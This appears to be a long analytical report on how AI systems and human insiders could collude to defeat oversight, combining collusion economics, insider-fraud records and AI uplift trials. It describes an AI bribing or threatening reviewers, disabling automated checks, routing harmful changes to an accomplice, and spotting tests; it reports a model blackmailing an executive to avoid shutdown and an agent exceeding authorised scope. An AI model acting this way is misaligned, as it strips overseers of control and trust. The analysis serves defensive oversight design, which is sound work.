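*Governing AI Agents* (2025) recommends principal-agent economics and agency law as a framework for thinking about AI agents. Suppose the principal is a company, the agent is an AI system and the supervisor is an employee who reviews the system's work. Tirole, Laffont and Martimort did not model this case, so applying the reward condition to it extends their theory, and none of what follows is a result they proved.

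An AI system usually has no money of its own, but many of the inducements that Laffont and Tirole list are non-monetary, such as future jobs, friendly relations and a firm's willingness not to criticise an agency in public. An AI system could do a reviewer's other work or help with a private project. A builder will not spend more than 100 to gain 100, but an AI system might give a reviewer help worth 150 with hardly any effort. A reward of 100 would then fail even if B were only 100. It would be safer to base the reward on the most valuable favour that the system could deliver.

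B is hard to define for an AI system. For the builder it is a sum of money, but for a misaligned system it would depend on aims the developer may not know about.

Threats need a different calculation, because a reviewer who expects to lose 200 by reporting will stay silent even if the reward for reporting is 60 or 90, whatever B is. But the threat works only if the reviewer believes it. Laffont and Tirole considered an agency that threatens to hide information unless consumers pay it. They concluded that the threat would normally fail, because the agency would still do better by reporting when the time came, unless it had a reputation for carrying out such threats at its own expense. An AI system that threatens a reviewer may also have little to gain from carrying out the threat once the reviewer has reported.

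The reward condition does not help with an unwitting accomplice, because someone who thinks the work is legitimate sees nothing to report.

A bribe of future favours works only if the recipient trusts the promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, found that a firm may prefer to influence regulators by offering the prospect of a well-paid job later rather than a hidden payment. Everyone can see the firm hiring former regulators, so current ones have reason to believe that it rewards leniency. An AI system would find it harder to make such a promise credible, because its operators can retrain or replace it at any time, and the version that made the promise may be gone before the favour is due. Immediate favours are therefore a more plausible bribe for an AI system to offer.

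Each party also has to work out whether the other is willing to collude. In Tirole's model, the builder knows exactly what the inspector holds, but *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies colluders who keep secrets from each other as well as from the principal. An AI system that approaches a reviewer does not know whether the reviewer will agree or report it, and the reviewer cannot easily tell whether the offer is sincere or part of a test. This uncertainty may help the company. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor remains useful under such conditions even when nobody can verify the supervisor's reports. This is encouraging because a reviewer's verdict on an AI system's work is often a judgement rather than a document like the soil test.

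The risk of a fine lowers the reward needed to stop a reviewer from taking a bribe. If one who takes a bribe has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined 200, the expected fine is 20, and the reward needed when k is 0.6 falls from 60 to 40. A fine does not deter an AI system that has no money. The company can retrain the system or shut it down, but the prospect deters only a system that expects to be caught and would rather avoid those consequences.

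Some evidence suggests that warnings alone have little effect. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told AI agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, their reasoning or both. The warnings generally reduced collusion between the agents, but only slightly. In one condition, the researchers only implicitly prompted an agent to collude, and a warning that its thoughts would be monitored was followed by significantly more collusion. Its written reasoning looked about as suspicious as it did without the warning. These agents were colluding with each other, not with a person, and a warning about monitoring is weaker than a penalty.

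*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that written rules only instruct an AI agent and do not bind it as an incentive would. Incentives still depend on someone noticing what the system did. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that reward and punishment are the usual remedies when an agent knows more than its principal, but that people can monitor an AI agent only if it is designed so that they can observe and understand its actions. A deceptive system can undermine both the monitoring and the feedback. If the reviewer colludes with the system, the company may never learn of the misconduct it would need to punish.

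### Independent checks

A company that cannot be sure of its reviewers can add a second check. Suppose, for illustration, that a person and an automated system both examine every change an AI agent makes, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful changes. If the two checks fail independently, 1 per cent of harmful changes (0.10 × 0.10) will get past both.

Now suppose that the person is an accomplice 5 per cent of the time and then lets every harmful change through. The person's overall miss rate is

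(0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.145

The automated check still catches nine in ten of the changes that get past the person, so the joint miss rate is 1.45 per cent (0.145 × 0.10 = 0.0145) rather than 1 per cent.

The result is much worse if an accomplice can also disable the automated check. In the 95 per cent of cases with an honest reviewer, both checks work and miss 1 per cent. In the other 5 per cent, neither works. The joint miss rate is

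(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.0595

or 5.95 per cent, about six times the original figure.

Testing each check separately would not reveal how often both fail together. In the last case, each check has an overall miss rate of 14.5 per cent. An analyst who assumed the checks were independent would multiply the two rates and expect a joint miss rate of 2.1 per cent, roughly a third of the true rate. The checks are not independent because one person can make both fail at once.

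The same arithmetic can be used to compare possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who can disable the automated check | 5.95% |
| The same, but the automated check misses only 1% | 5.10% |
| One reviewer, who cannot disable the automated check | 1.45% |
| Two reviewers, who can disable it only by acting together | 0.44% |
| The same, but if one reviewer is an accomplice, the other is too half the time | 2.64% |

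Making the automated check ten times better achieves very little, because an accomplice can disable it just as easily. Removing the accomplice's power to disable it achieves far more. Adding a second reviewer helps greatly if the two reviewers are independent, but much less if the same cause, such as a shared grievance or a persuasive AI system, tends to lead both to collude.

The 5 per cent figure also depends on harmful changes reaching reviewers at random. If the AI agent could choose its reviewer, it might send every harmful change to the one accomplice on a team of twenty, and the joint miss rate would be 10 per cent even with an automated check that nobody could disable. Assigning reviewers at random takes little effort and guards against this.

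The real values of k, B and the accomplice rate have to come from evidence outside these models, and records of human insiders are at best a partial guide to how often a reviewer might help an AI system. The conclusions also depend on how a model represents collusion. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, make this point after comparing two studies of whether a principal should put one agent in charge of another. Laffont and Martimort found in 1998 that such delegation could reduce collusion when communication was limited, while Mookherjee and Tsumagari found in 2004 that it generally did not help when communication was free.

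An overseer can also agree not to look, which resembles disabling a check. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from hiding what an inspection has found. Suppose each inspection takes the inspector effort worth 1 and turns up a test one time in ten. An inspector who stops looking saves effort worth 10 for every test that would have turned up, so the reward has to rise from 60 to 70. The difference shrinks as inspection becomes easier and more productive. The paper likewise finds that a principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

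Economists have also studied whether dividing oversight between separate bodies helps. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators can make collusion easier to prevent, even if none is especially public-spirited. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compared a single body that inspects a firm both before and after an accident with two separate bodies. They assumed that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pay. A firm with a single monitor can keep each bribe small by spreading payments over many occasions. With two monitors, it loses this advantage, and the second may expose its deal with the first.

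Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board for the investigations. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged the two offices that handled safety policy and safety oversight at its sites, and Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this was wise. One argument against separating powers is that corruption can get worse when several officials each demand their own bribe, as Shleifer and Vishny found in 1993. Hiriart and colleagues reply that their model treats the amount at stake as fixed and ignores how institutions might respond.

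*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts separation to groups of AI agents that might collude with each other. It proposes that the team tuning the agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors should periodically review the logs. The same rule would suit a company worried about human accomplices, because it keeps the people who most want the agent's work approved from being able to disable a check. The paper also proposes rotating the agents' partners and overseers, since collusion depends on stable relationships. Rotating human reviewers would give an AI system less time to do favours for any one of them, though each new reviewer would know less about the system's normal behaviour.

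## Records of human insiders, and AI treated as an insider

Nobody has counted how often employees help AI systems defeat oversight, so the nearest evidence is how often employees help each other do it. Between a tenth and a half of recorded insider cases involve more than one person, depending on the collection.

### How often insiders act together

The largest collection is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The ACFE surveys its members every two years about frauds people committed against their own employers. The 2026 edition covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Slightly under half of the cases had more than one perpetrator.

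| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

The median fraud lasted 12 months in all three groups, so the larger groups took money faster rather than for longer. A lone fraudster typically cost the employer $4,600 a month, and a group of three or more cost $27,000. Part of this roughly sixfold gap arises because more people shared the money. Divided among three people, $324,000 comes to $108,000 each, about twice what a lone fraudster took.

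About half of the accomplices (48 per cent) were other employees, but many worked elsewhere, including suppliers (29 per cent) and customers (11 per cent). An employee who takes advice from a public AI model also has outside help that the employer may be unable to monitor.

ACFE reports how frauds were detected across all cases, without separating those with one perpetrator from those with several. Tips exposed 43 per cent, internal audits 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent and automated monitoring only 3 per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees. Collusion could plausibly make tips more common, because more people know about the fraud, or less common, because some of those who might have reported it are taking part.

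CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, began studying insider crime in 2001 with support from the US Secret Service. It collected more than 700 cases in about ten years. CMU/SEI (2012), a study of fraud in the financial sector, compared 67 cases involving insiders with 13 committed entirely by outsiders. It concluded that most cases do not involve collusion.

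CMU/SEI found collusion in 13 of the 67 insider cases, or 19 per cent. It reported the figure as 16 per cent, which seems to be a share of all 80 cases. The share rises to 25 per cent without the 14 insider cases in which nobody knew whether the insider had help. Nine of the 13 insiders colluded only with outsiders, three with both outsiders and colleagues, and one only with a colleague.

The study also found that managers who involved junior staff in their frauds mostly did so without the staff's knowledge. It apparently did not count these employees as colluding, since it defined collusion as one party recruiting another. This matters for AI because a misaligned system might well find it easier to deceive employees than to recruit them.

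Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected mistakes from several industries for the managers of nuclear sites. Insider conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database they used. In 1998, a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

Even so, many nuclear security systems are designed to handle only one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most rated a single insider a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

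### What the records leave out

These collections differ partly because of how their cases were selected. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. If joint frauds tend to be larger, they are over-represented in ACFE's data.

The effect could be large. Suppose that each examiner investigated five frauds, that 13 per cent of all frauds were joint, and that a joint fraud was always larger than a lone one. The chance that an examiner had at least one joint fraud to report would be

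1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50

So a true share of 13 per cent could produce a reported share of about half, close to ACFE's 49 per cent. This is an extreme case, since some lone frauds are very large, but it shows why ACFE's figure can't be taken as the share of all frauds that involve collusion.

CMU/SEI used cases that reached prosecutors and acknowledged that these may not be typical. Victims often have reasons to keep a case private. In ACFE's survey, 46 per cent of organisations did not refer the fraud to law enforcement, and 35 per cent of those cited fear of bad publicity.

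A more basic problem is that every collection contains only insiders who were caught. Suppose lone and joint frauds are equally common, but employers catch 60 per cent of the lone ones and 30 per cent of the joint ones. Joint frauds would then make up a third of the recorded cases. Joint frauds could instead be overrepresented, because a secret shared by five people is harder to keep. Investigators may also catch one member of a group and miss the others, and so record a joint fraud as a lone one. The equal durations in ACFE's data don't show whether employers catch joint frauds as often as lone ones, because an undiscovered fraud has no recorded duration.

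It is also unclear how much of the extra loss collusion causes. ACFE suggests that people working together can get past controls more easily, which is probably true. But larger schemes may also need more people. A fraud that depends on false invoices from a real supplier may need someone at the supplier, and a bribe needs someone to pay it. We therefore can't conclude that gaining an AI helper would raise a lone fraudster's take from $55,000 to $125,000.

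The older records also describe people with limited technical skill. In 65 of CMU/SEI's 80 cases the culprit was not technical, and most used systems they already had permission to use. An AI model could supply the skills those insiders lacked, and past cases are a poor guide to what would happen if it did.

### How colleagues and managers missed the warnings

Insiders often worry the people around them before they act. Bunn and Sagan cite a CERT study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had already behaved in ways that supervisors or coworkers noticed, but the organisations did nothing about it.

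Bunn and Sagan explain this mainly by incentives. Their longest example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Staff at each local post destroyed his detailed personal files when he moved on, and the evaluations that followed him were all positive. His superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base, where they would no longer have to deal with him. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look like discrimination.

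Two offices of a counterterrorism task force also knew Hasan had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his later messages, and neither was. Teams responsible for separate branches of a safety case could make the same mistake.

Coworkers can be just as reluctant to report. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemeni authorities later arrested for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did.

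Leaders sometimes overrule a warning because they like or need the person it concerns. In 1984, after Indian troops had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. The prime minister refused because moving them would have undermined her claim to be secular. Two of the guards, one of them her personal favourite, then killed her. Guards are a more general problem too. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, they were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

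Guards can also stop paying attention without meaning any harm. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. The intruders were outsiders, but an employee who reviews hundreds of harmless alerts about an AI agent could easily stop paying attention too.

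Hindsight makes these failures look easier to avoid than they were. The 97 per cent figure covers only saboteurs and leaves out harmless employees who also worry their colleagues. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, including 10 saboteurs. If nearly all the saboteurs and one in ten of the other employees cause concern, managers will have about 1,000 people to consider, of whom only about 1 in 100 will be a saboteur. The same caution applies to ACFE's finding that 84 per cent of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most commonly living beyond their means.

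### Measures that assume a lone insider

Four standard measures against insiders depend, in different ways, on people not working together.

| Measure | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The employer checks each person's history and may repeat the check | The danger is visible in one person's record |
| Separation of duties | Different people carry out different steps of a sensitive task | Those people will not combine their access to do harm |
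| Two-person rule | Two people must act together or approve an action | At least one of them will refuse to do wrong |
| Reporting by colleagues | Coworkers pass on their suspicions | Someone who notices is not involved and is willing to report |

Vetting assesses people one at a time, so it may find nothing wrong with two employees who only become dangerous after they meet. It can also miss people who turn to crime after they are hired. In ACFE's cases, 64 per cent of the employers had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing alarming. The people whom vetting kept out never had the chance to commit a fraud and do not appear in the data, so these figures don't show that vetting is useless.

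Coercion can defeat both vetting and the two-person rule. In 2004 a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule protected the bank against either manager acting alone, but not against coercion of both.

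Separation of duties failed more simply in the one CMU/SEI case where insiders colluded only with each other. Two employees with access to different parts of their employer's intellectual property pooled what they had. AI agents could make this easier, because separation of duties depends on two accounts belonging to two people who can disagree. An employee who can request payments and also directs an agent that can approve them effectively holds both permissions. An employer should probably count an agent's permissions as belonging to everyone who can direct it.

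Reporting by colleagues may suffer most when a model replaces a human accomplice. A guided insider who gets technical help from a model needs fewer human helpers, so fewer people know enough to send a tip. The model also lacks the signs that can expose a human accomplice, such as an expensive car or a quarrel with a partner over the money.

A model could, however, report the employee. Apollo Research lists whistleblowing among the behaviours that could make a model an insider risk, because a model that covertly sends classified information to outsiders has leaked it. But a model that reports suspected fraud to its employer's security team does what employers ask of human employees. A company that trained its models never to report anyone would avoid some leaks and false accusations, but it would also lose a possible source of reports about wrongdoing.

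Some measures still work when several people are involved. A surprise audit can expose a joint fraud as well as a lone one, provided that the auditor is honest and nobody warns the culprits. ACFE found a median loss of $74,000 at organisations that ran surprise audits and $149,000 at those that did not. The median was $65,000 at organisations that rotated jobs or made staff take holidays, so that somebody else had to do their work for a while, and $128,000 at those that did not. These are correlations, and employers that run surprise audits are probably more careful in other ways.

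Of the 18 measures ACFE examined, rewards for whistleblowers had the weakest association with losses. The median loss was $100,000 with rewards and $108,000 without them, although the frauds ended sooner with rewards, after 8 months rather than 12. These figures are weak evidence against Laffont and Tirole's proposal to outbid the briber, because their theory predicts that a reward worth less than the bribe will fail, and ACFE does not give the size of the rewards.

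### The argument that an AI system is an insider

Many organisations now trust AI systems with access much as they trust employees. Martin and Mercer base their argument on this similarity and compare human and AI insiders on six main characteristics: whether the insider means to do harm, how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn harmful, what they can reach, and how competent they are. All six can apply to an AI system, though intention is the least clear, because a harmful aim might come from the system's design, its instructions or neither.

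Martin and Mercer then sort security measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and governance. Most measures in the last two groups apply to AI almost unchanged, including limits on access, automated monitoring and channels for reporting concerns. The first group needs more adaptation because a model has no criminal record or employment history. They suggest testing the model before deployment, assessing its training data, and reading its model card, a document describing its purpose and test results, much as an employer reads a CV. In their earlier RUSI commentary, they predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones.

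Apollo Research makes a narrower argument, about AI models in the US government. It reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. Models already have authorised access, since they run on classified networks, and GenAI.mil, a US military AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also tried sabotage, blackmail and copying their own weights. Apollo Research concludes that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. But most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover models.

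This is a good argument for widening the rules. A leaked intelligence report does the same damage whether an analyst or a model leaked it, and an agency that monitors only its analysts will miss leaks by models. But the memo also concludes that the models themselves are functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. That does not follow, because two insiders who can do the same harm may still need different measures to stop them.

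### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is weakest on motive. Personnel security relies heavily on knowing why people betray their employers. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of the cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a demotion or dismissal, and employers can address that by handling complaints well and dealing with bullying managers. Graves (2026) points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that AI models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion.

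Martin and Mercer thought it unlikely that an AI system would turn hostile solely because its operators were about to retire it. This looks too confident after Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which a model threatened an executive who was planning to shut it down that afternoon. Graves reports Anthropic's later explanation that the model may have been following a script learned from fiction about machines that resist being switched off. If so, Martin and Mercer may be right that models do not resent retirement, but a model that follows such a script is still dangerous. The behaviour also seems to respond to training, since Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a newer model's blackmail rate was near zero.

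Each employee is a different person, but an organisation may run thousands of copies of one model. Martin and Mercer do not include this difference among their characteristics, and Apollo Research mentions the number of users without discussing the implications. If one analyst in a thousand is disloyal, the other 999 can still do their jobs and may notice. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, so the copies may all fail in the same situation. Another copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice for the second party in a two-person rule. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should help unless the vendors' training produced the same flaw in both.

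Copies do make vetting easier. An employer can interview a job applicant for a few hours, but can put a model through thousands of test situations. Martin and Mercer think a full evaluation might take only a day. Graves adds that engineers can pause a model, copy it and partly inspect its internal activity, none of which anyone can do to a human officer. Graves argues that an agency would find it hard to defend not inspecting a model when it could have.

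A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool's output suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said in their answers. Similarly, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who also spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether he was under investigation. An AI agent with broad access to a company's files might also be able to learn about its own monitoring, so the company should keep records of that monitoring out of the agent's reach.

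A model also needs vetting more often than a person does, because developers can change it overnight and an evaluation done before an update covers only the old version. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgraded system may get less scrutiny than the original did. Graves recommends repeating the checks when the training process, the model's task or the known threats change.

Deterrence carries over least well from human insiders to AI. Employers in ACFE's survey dismissed 68 per cent of the fraudsters, and prosecution can lead to prison. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent sanction for AI, but they aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate the system, a more realistic target. When a person and a model act together, the threat of punishment therefore has to deter mainly the person, and it cannot deter an unwitting accomplice.

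### A human and an AI insider together

Martin and Mercer mention in passing several ways in which a person and an AI system could act together. An AI system could help a human insider avoid detection, a malicious employee could turn an AI system against the organisation, and a system could persuade an administrator to give it more access by claiming to need it for its work. These correspond roughly to a guided insider, a subverted system and an unwitting accomplice. Martin and Mercer list defences against human and AI insiders in separate columns, and none is aimed specifically at the two acting together.

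Apollo Research's memo does not consider joint action, although it comes close. It includes cleared personnel among the resources to which models have access, alongside documents and networks. It also discusses blackmail, but classifies it as a possible unauthorised disclosure because the model might reveal the secret. The greater danger may be that the threat works, giving the model a coerced accomplice with a security clearance. A programme that looks only for leaked information would miss this, because nothing would have leaked.

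Running as many copies also gives a model more potential accomplices. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would knowingly help with a serious crime. A human insider who knows 20 colleagues well has about a 2 per cent chance of knowing at least one who would help. For a model that works with 1,000 employees, the chance is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The model still has to find the right person, and asking everyone would quickly get it reported. But if it reads staff messages, it might learn who is in debt or angry with a manager, which people who recruit insiders also try to find out.

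Graves proposes a new kind of counterintelligence officer who would track which AI agents used which data, which reports they helped write, and whether they behaved differently when the stakes were high. The officer could also record which employees approved an agent's unusual requests. Investigators would then know whom to interview if an agent misbehaved, and which agents' logs to read if an employee came under suspicion.

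## Trials of how much AI help improves human performance

Researchers can use fraud records to compare people who acted alone with people who had help, but the two groups may also differ in ambition, seniority and much else. They can avoid this problem by running experiments that decide at random who gets help. Several research teams have run such experiments with an AI model as the helper, often to find out whether AI would make an outsider more dangerous.

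### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial starts by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without AI. If volunteers could choose, the most skilled might all choose the same way, and nobody could tell whether the AI or their skill made the difference. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average if they are large enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial can still go wrong if, for example, the model changes halfway through or people in the group without AI secretly use it.

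The comparison group normally has the internet but no AI, because researchers want to know what AI adds to what anyone can already find. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. The interviewees said such a group is increasingly hard to set up because so many everyday tools now include AI. Some researchers block AI sites on the laptops they hand out. Others offer an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to having used AI and the researchers can exclude their data.

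Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a proxy task, which is harmless but needs similar skills. They also choose an outcome measure, such as accuracy or whether the person finished. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends reporting the result as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with AI as without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small trial, however, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If 2 per cent of people could do the task unaided, a group of 20 would have no successes about two-thirds of the time.

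Many early trials were small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, with reported ratios from 0.94 to 2.5. Four of the nine have no stated number of participants, and one had only eight people in each group.

### Two studies of novices in biology

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time,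 including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety filters switched off.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. With only nine successes in total, the trial had little power to detect anything but a very large effect.

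The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It put the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI probably helped a little, but the trial can't rule out that it made no difference.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and about 17 per cent with it, and novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

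Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with AI (roughly 17 to 83) to the odds without it (roughly 5 to 95). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is the fairer number to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory.

The study was also less tightly controlled. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, and the researchers had them alternate between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or without it. The gain is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it, but ten people is a small sample for generalising about novices.

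### Why the two results differ

The obvious explanation is that only one of the studies involved physical laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with work of this kind. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have felt this too. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of only describing it.

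But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI appeared to have planned the task correctly, but only 12 finished it, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original analysis.

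Why novices fail affects how much newer models will help them. A better model will help only slightly if novices lack manual skill, but uplift should grow as models improve if the cause is the model's mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. A skilled technician who wanted to cause harm would already have the manual ability that the novices lacked, so the 1.42 figure may be of little use for estimating how much AI would help an insider.

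Novices also seem not to make full use of a model's abilities. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed novices using them. In the laboratory study, 40 per cent of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, although those who used AI more did not do noticeably better.

### A trial with experienced security testers

The most recent trial, from November 2026, used experienced people and a newer model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which a client authorises specialists to attack its network and report the weaknesses they find. They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. The AI was a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical simulated network. The researchers also ran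 the same agent once without a person.

| Study | Model generation | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: finished the core laboratory tasks | Mid-2025 | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on biology problems | Mid-2025 | About 5% | About 17% | Often higher than people with AI |
| Yu and colleagues: found weaknesses in the internal network | 2026 | 15% | 65% | No success in one run |

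Testers with AI found an average of 15.3 confirmed weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without it. The highest individual score, however, came from someone working without AI. The agent alone found 22 weaknesses, but all of them were in the outer part of the network.

The interaction records suggest that people helped by redirecting the agent or pressing it to continue. One tester saw that the agent was making no progress on a target and sent it to another, which led into the internal network. In the run without a person, the agent kept working on the first target. Another tester rejected the agent's assessment that it had run out of options, and the agent then found a way in. A third accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on whether the person knows when to overrule the model.

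AI also led testers to break the rules more often. The client had authorised testing on only part of the network, and 15 of the 20 testers with AI went outside that part at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. In one case, the agent proposed an out-of-bounds target in a list of options and the tester selected it. The agent treated that choice as permission and carried on even after recognising that the original instructions did not include the target. Neither the tester nor the agent seems to have set out to break the rules, so the case is a good example of a careless operator with a misdirected agent.

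People restrained the agent to some extent. It made 73 out-of-bounds attempts when it worked alone, and 16 of the 20 testers it assisted made fewer. Violations would rise sharply at a company whose staff adopted AI, but they might fall at a company that replaced an unsupervised agent with a supervised one.

### What these trials leave out

None of the participants had an insider's access. The security testers started outside the network and spent much of their time trying to get in, but an employee can already log in and would want help with what to do next. These trials don't measure how much a model would help at that stage. The novices in the biology studies are even less like the technician or engineer who might become a guided insider.

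The models had no known aims, so participants who relied on them risked only unintentional errors in their advice. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If a model were misaligned, the same habit would make it easier for the model to use a person as an unwitting accomplice. A trial that rewards only correct answers will count deference as a strength whether or not the model is misaligned.

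Researchers recorded what the participants did, but no guard or reviewer would have intervened if they had looked suspicious. The laboratory novices could also repeat a failed task as often as they liked, whereas real insiders may get only one attempt before somebody questions them.

None of the three trials measured whether participants avoided detection, and doing so could change the results considerably. The security testers with AI assistance made 505 out-of-bounds attempts, compared with 8 by those without assistance. On a monitored network, activity like that might well set off alarms, and some of the 65 per cent who got inside would have been caught. A different model might help people avoid detection, in which case these trials would underestimate the uplift. Red-team exercises include people who try to avoid detection, but they rarely have a comparison group.

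Trials also rely on volunteers, because researchers cannot recruit the malicious people they most want to know about. This limits studies of worst-case misuse, which made up seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. A trial can show what people are able to do with AI, but testing whether they are willing to cheat with its help requires a different kind of experiment.

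### A trial of a hybrid team

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and both together. Adding reviewers, and counting only the successes the reviewers miss, would test how well a human-AI team evades oversight.

In one possible trial, a fictional company wants a travel plan for its staff, and its written rules exclude a certain hotel. The researchers privately ask some participants to get that hotel into the final plan. Reviewers check every plan, earning a bonus for each violation they catch and losing money for each false accusation. An attempt succeeds only if the hotel stays in the plan and no reviewer questions it. Nobody can use the result to hurt anyone, but the task requires a person or model to break a rule while under observation.

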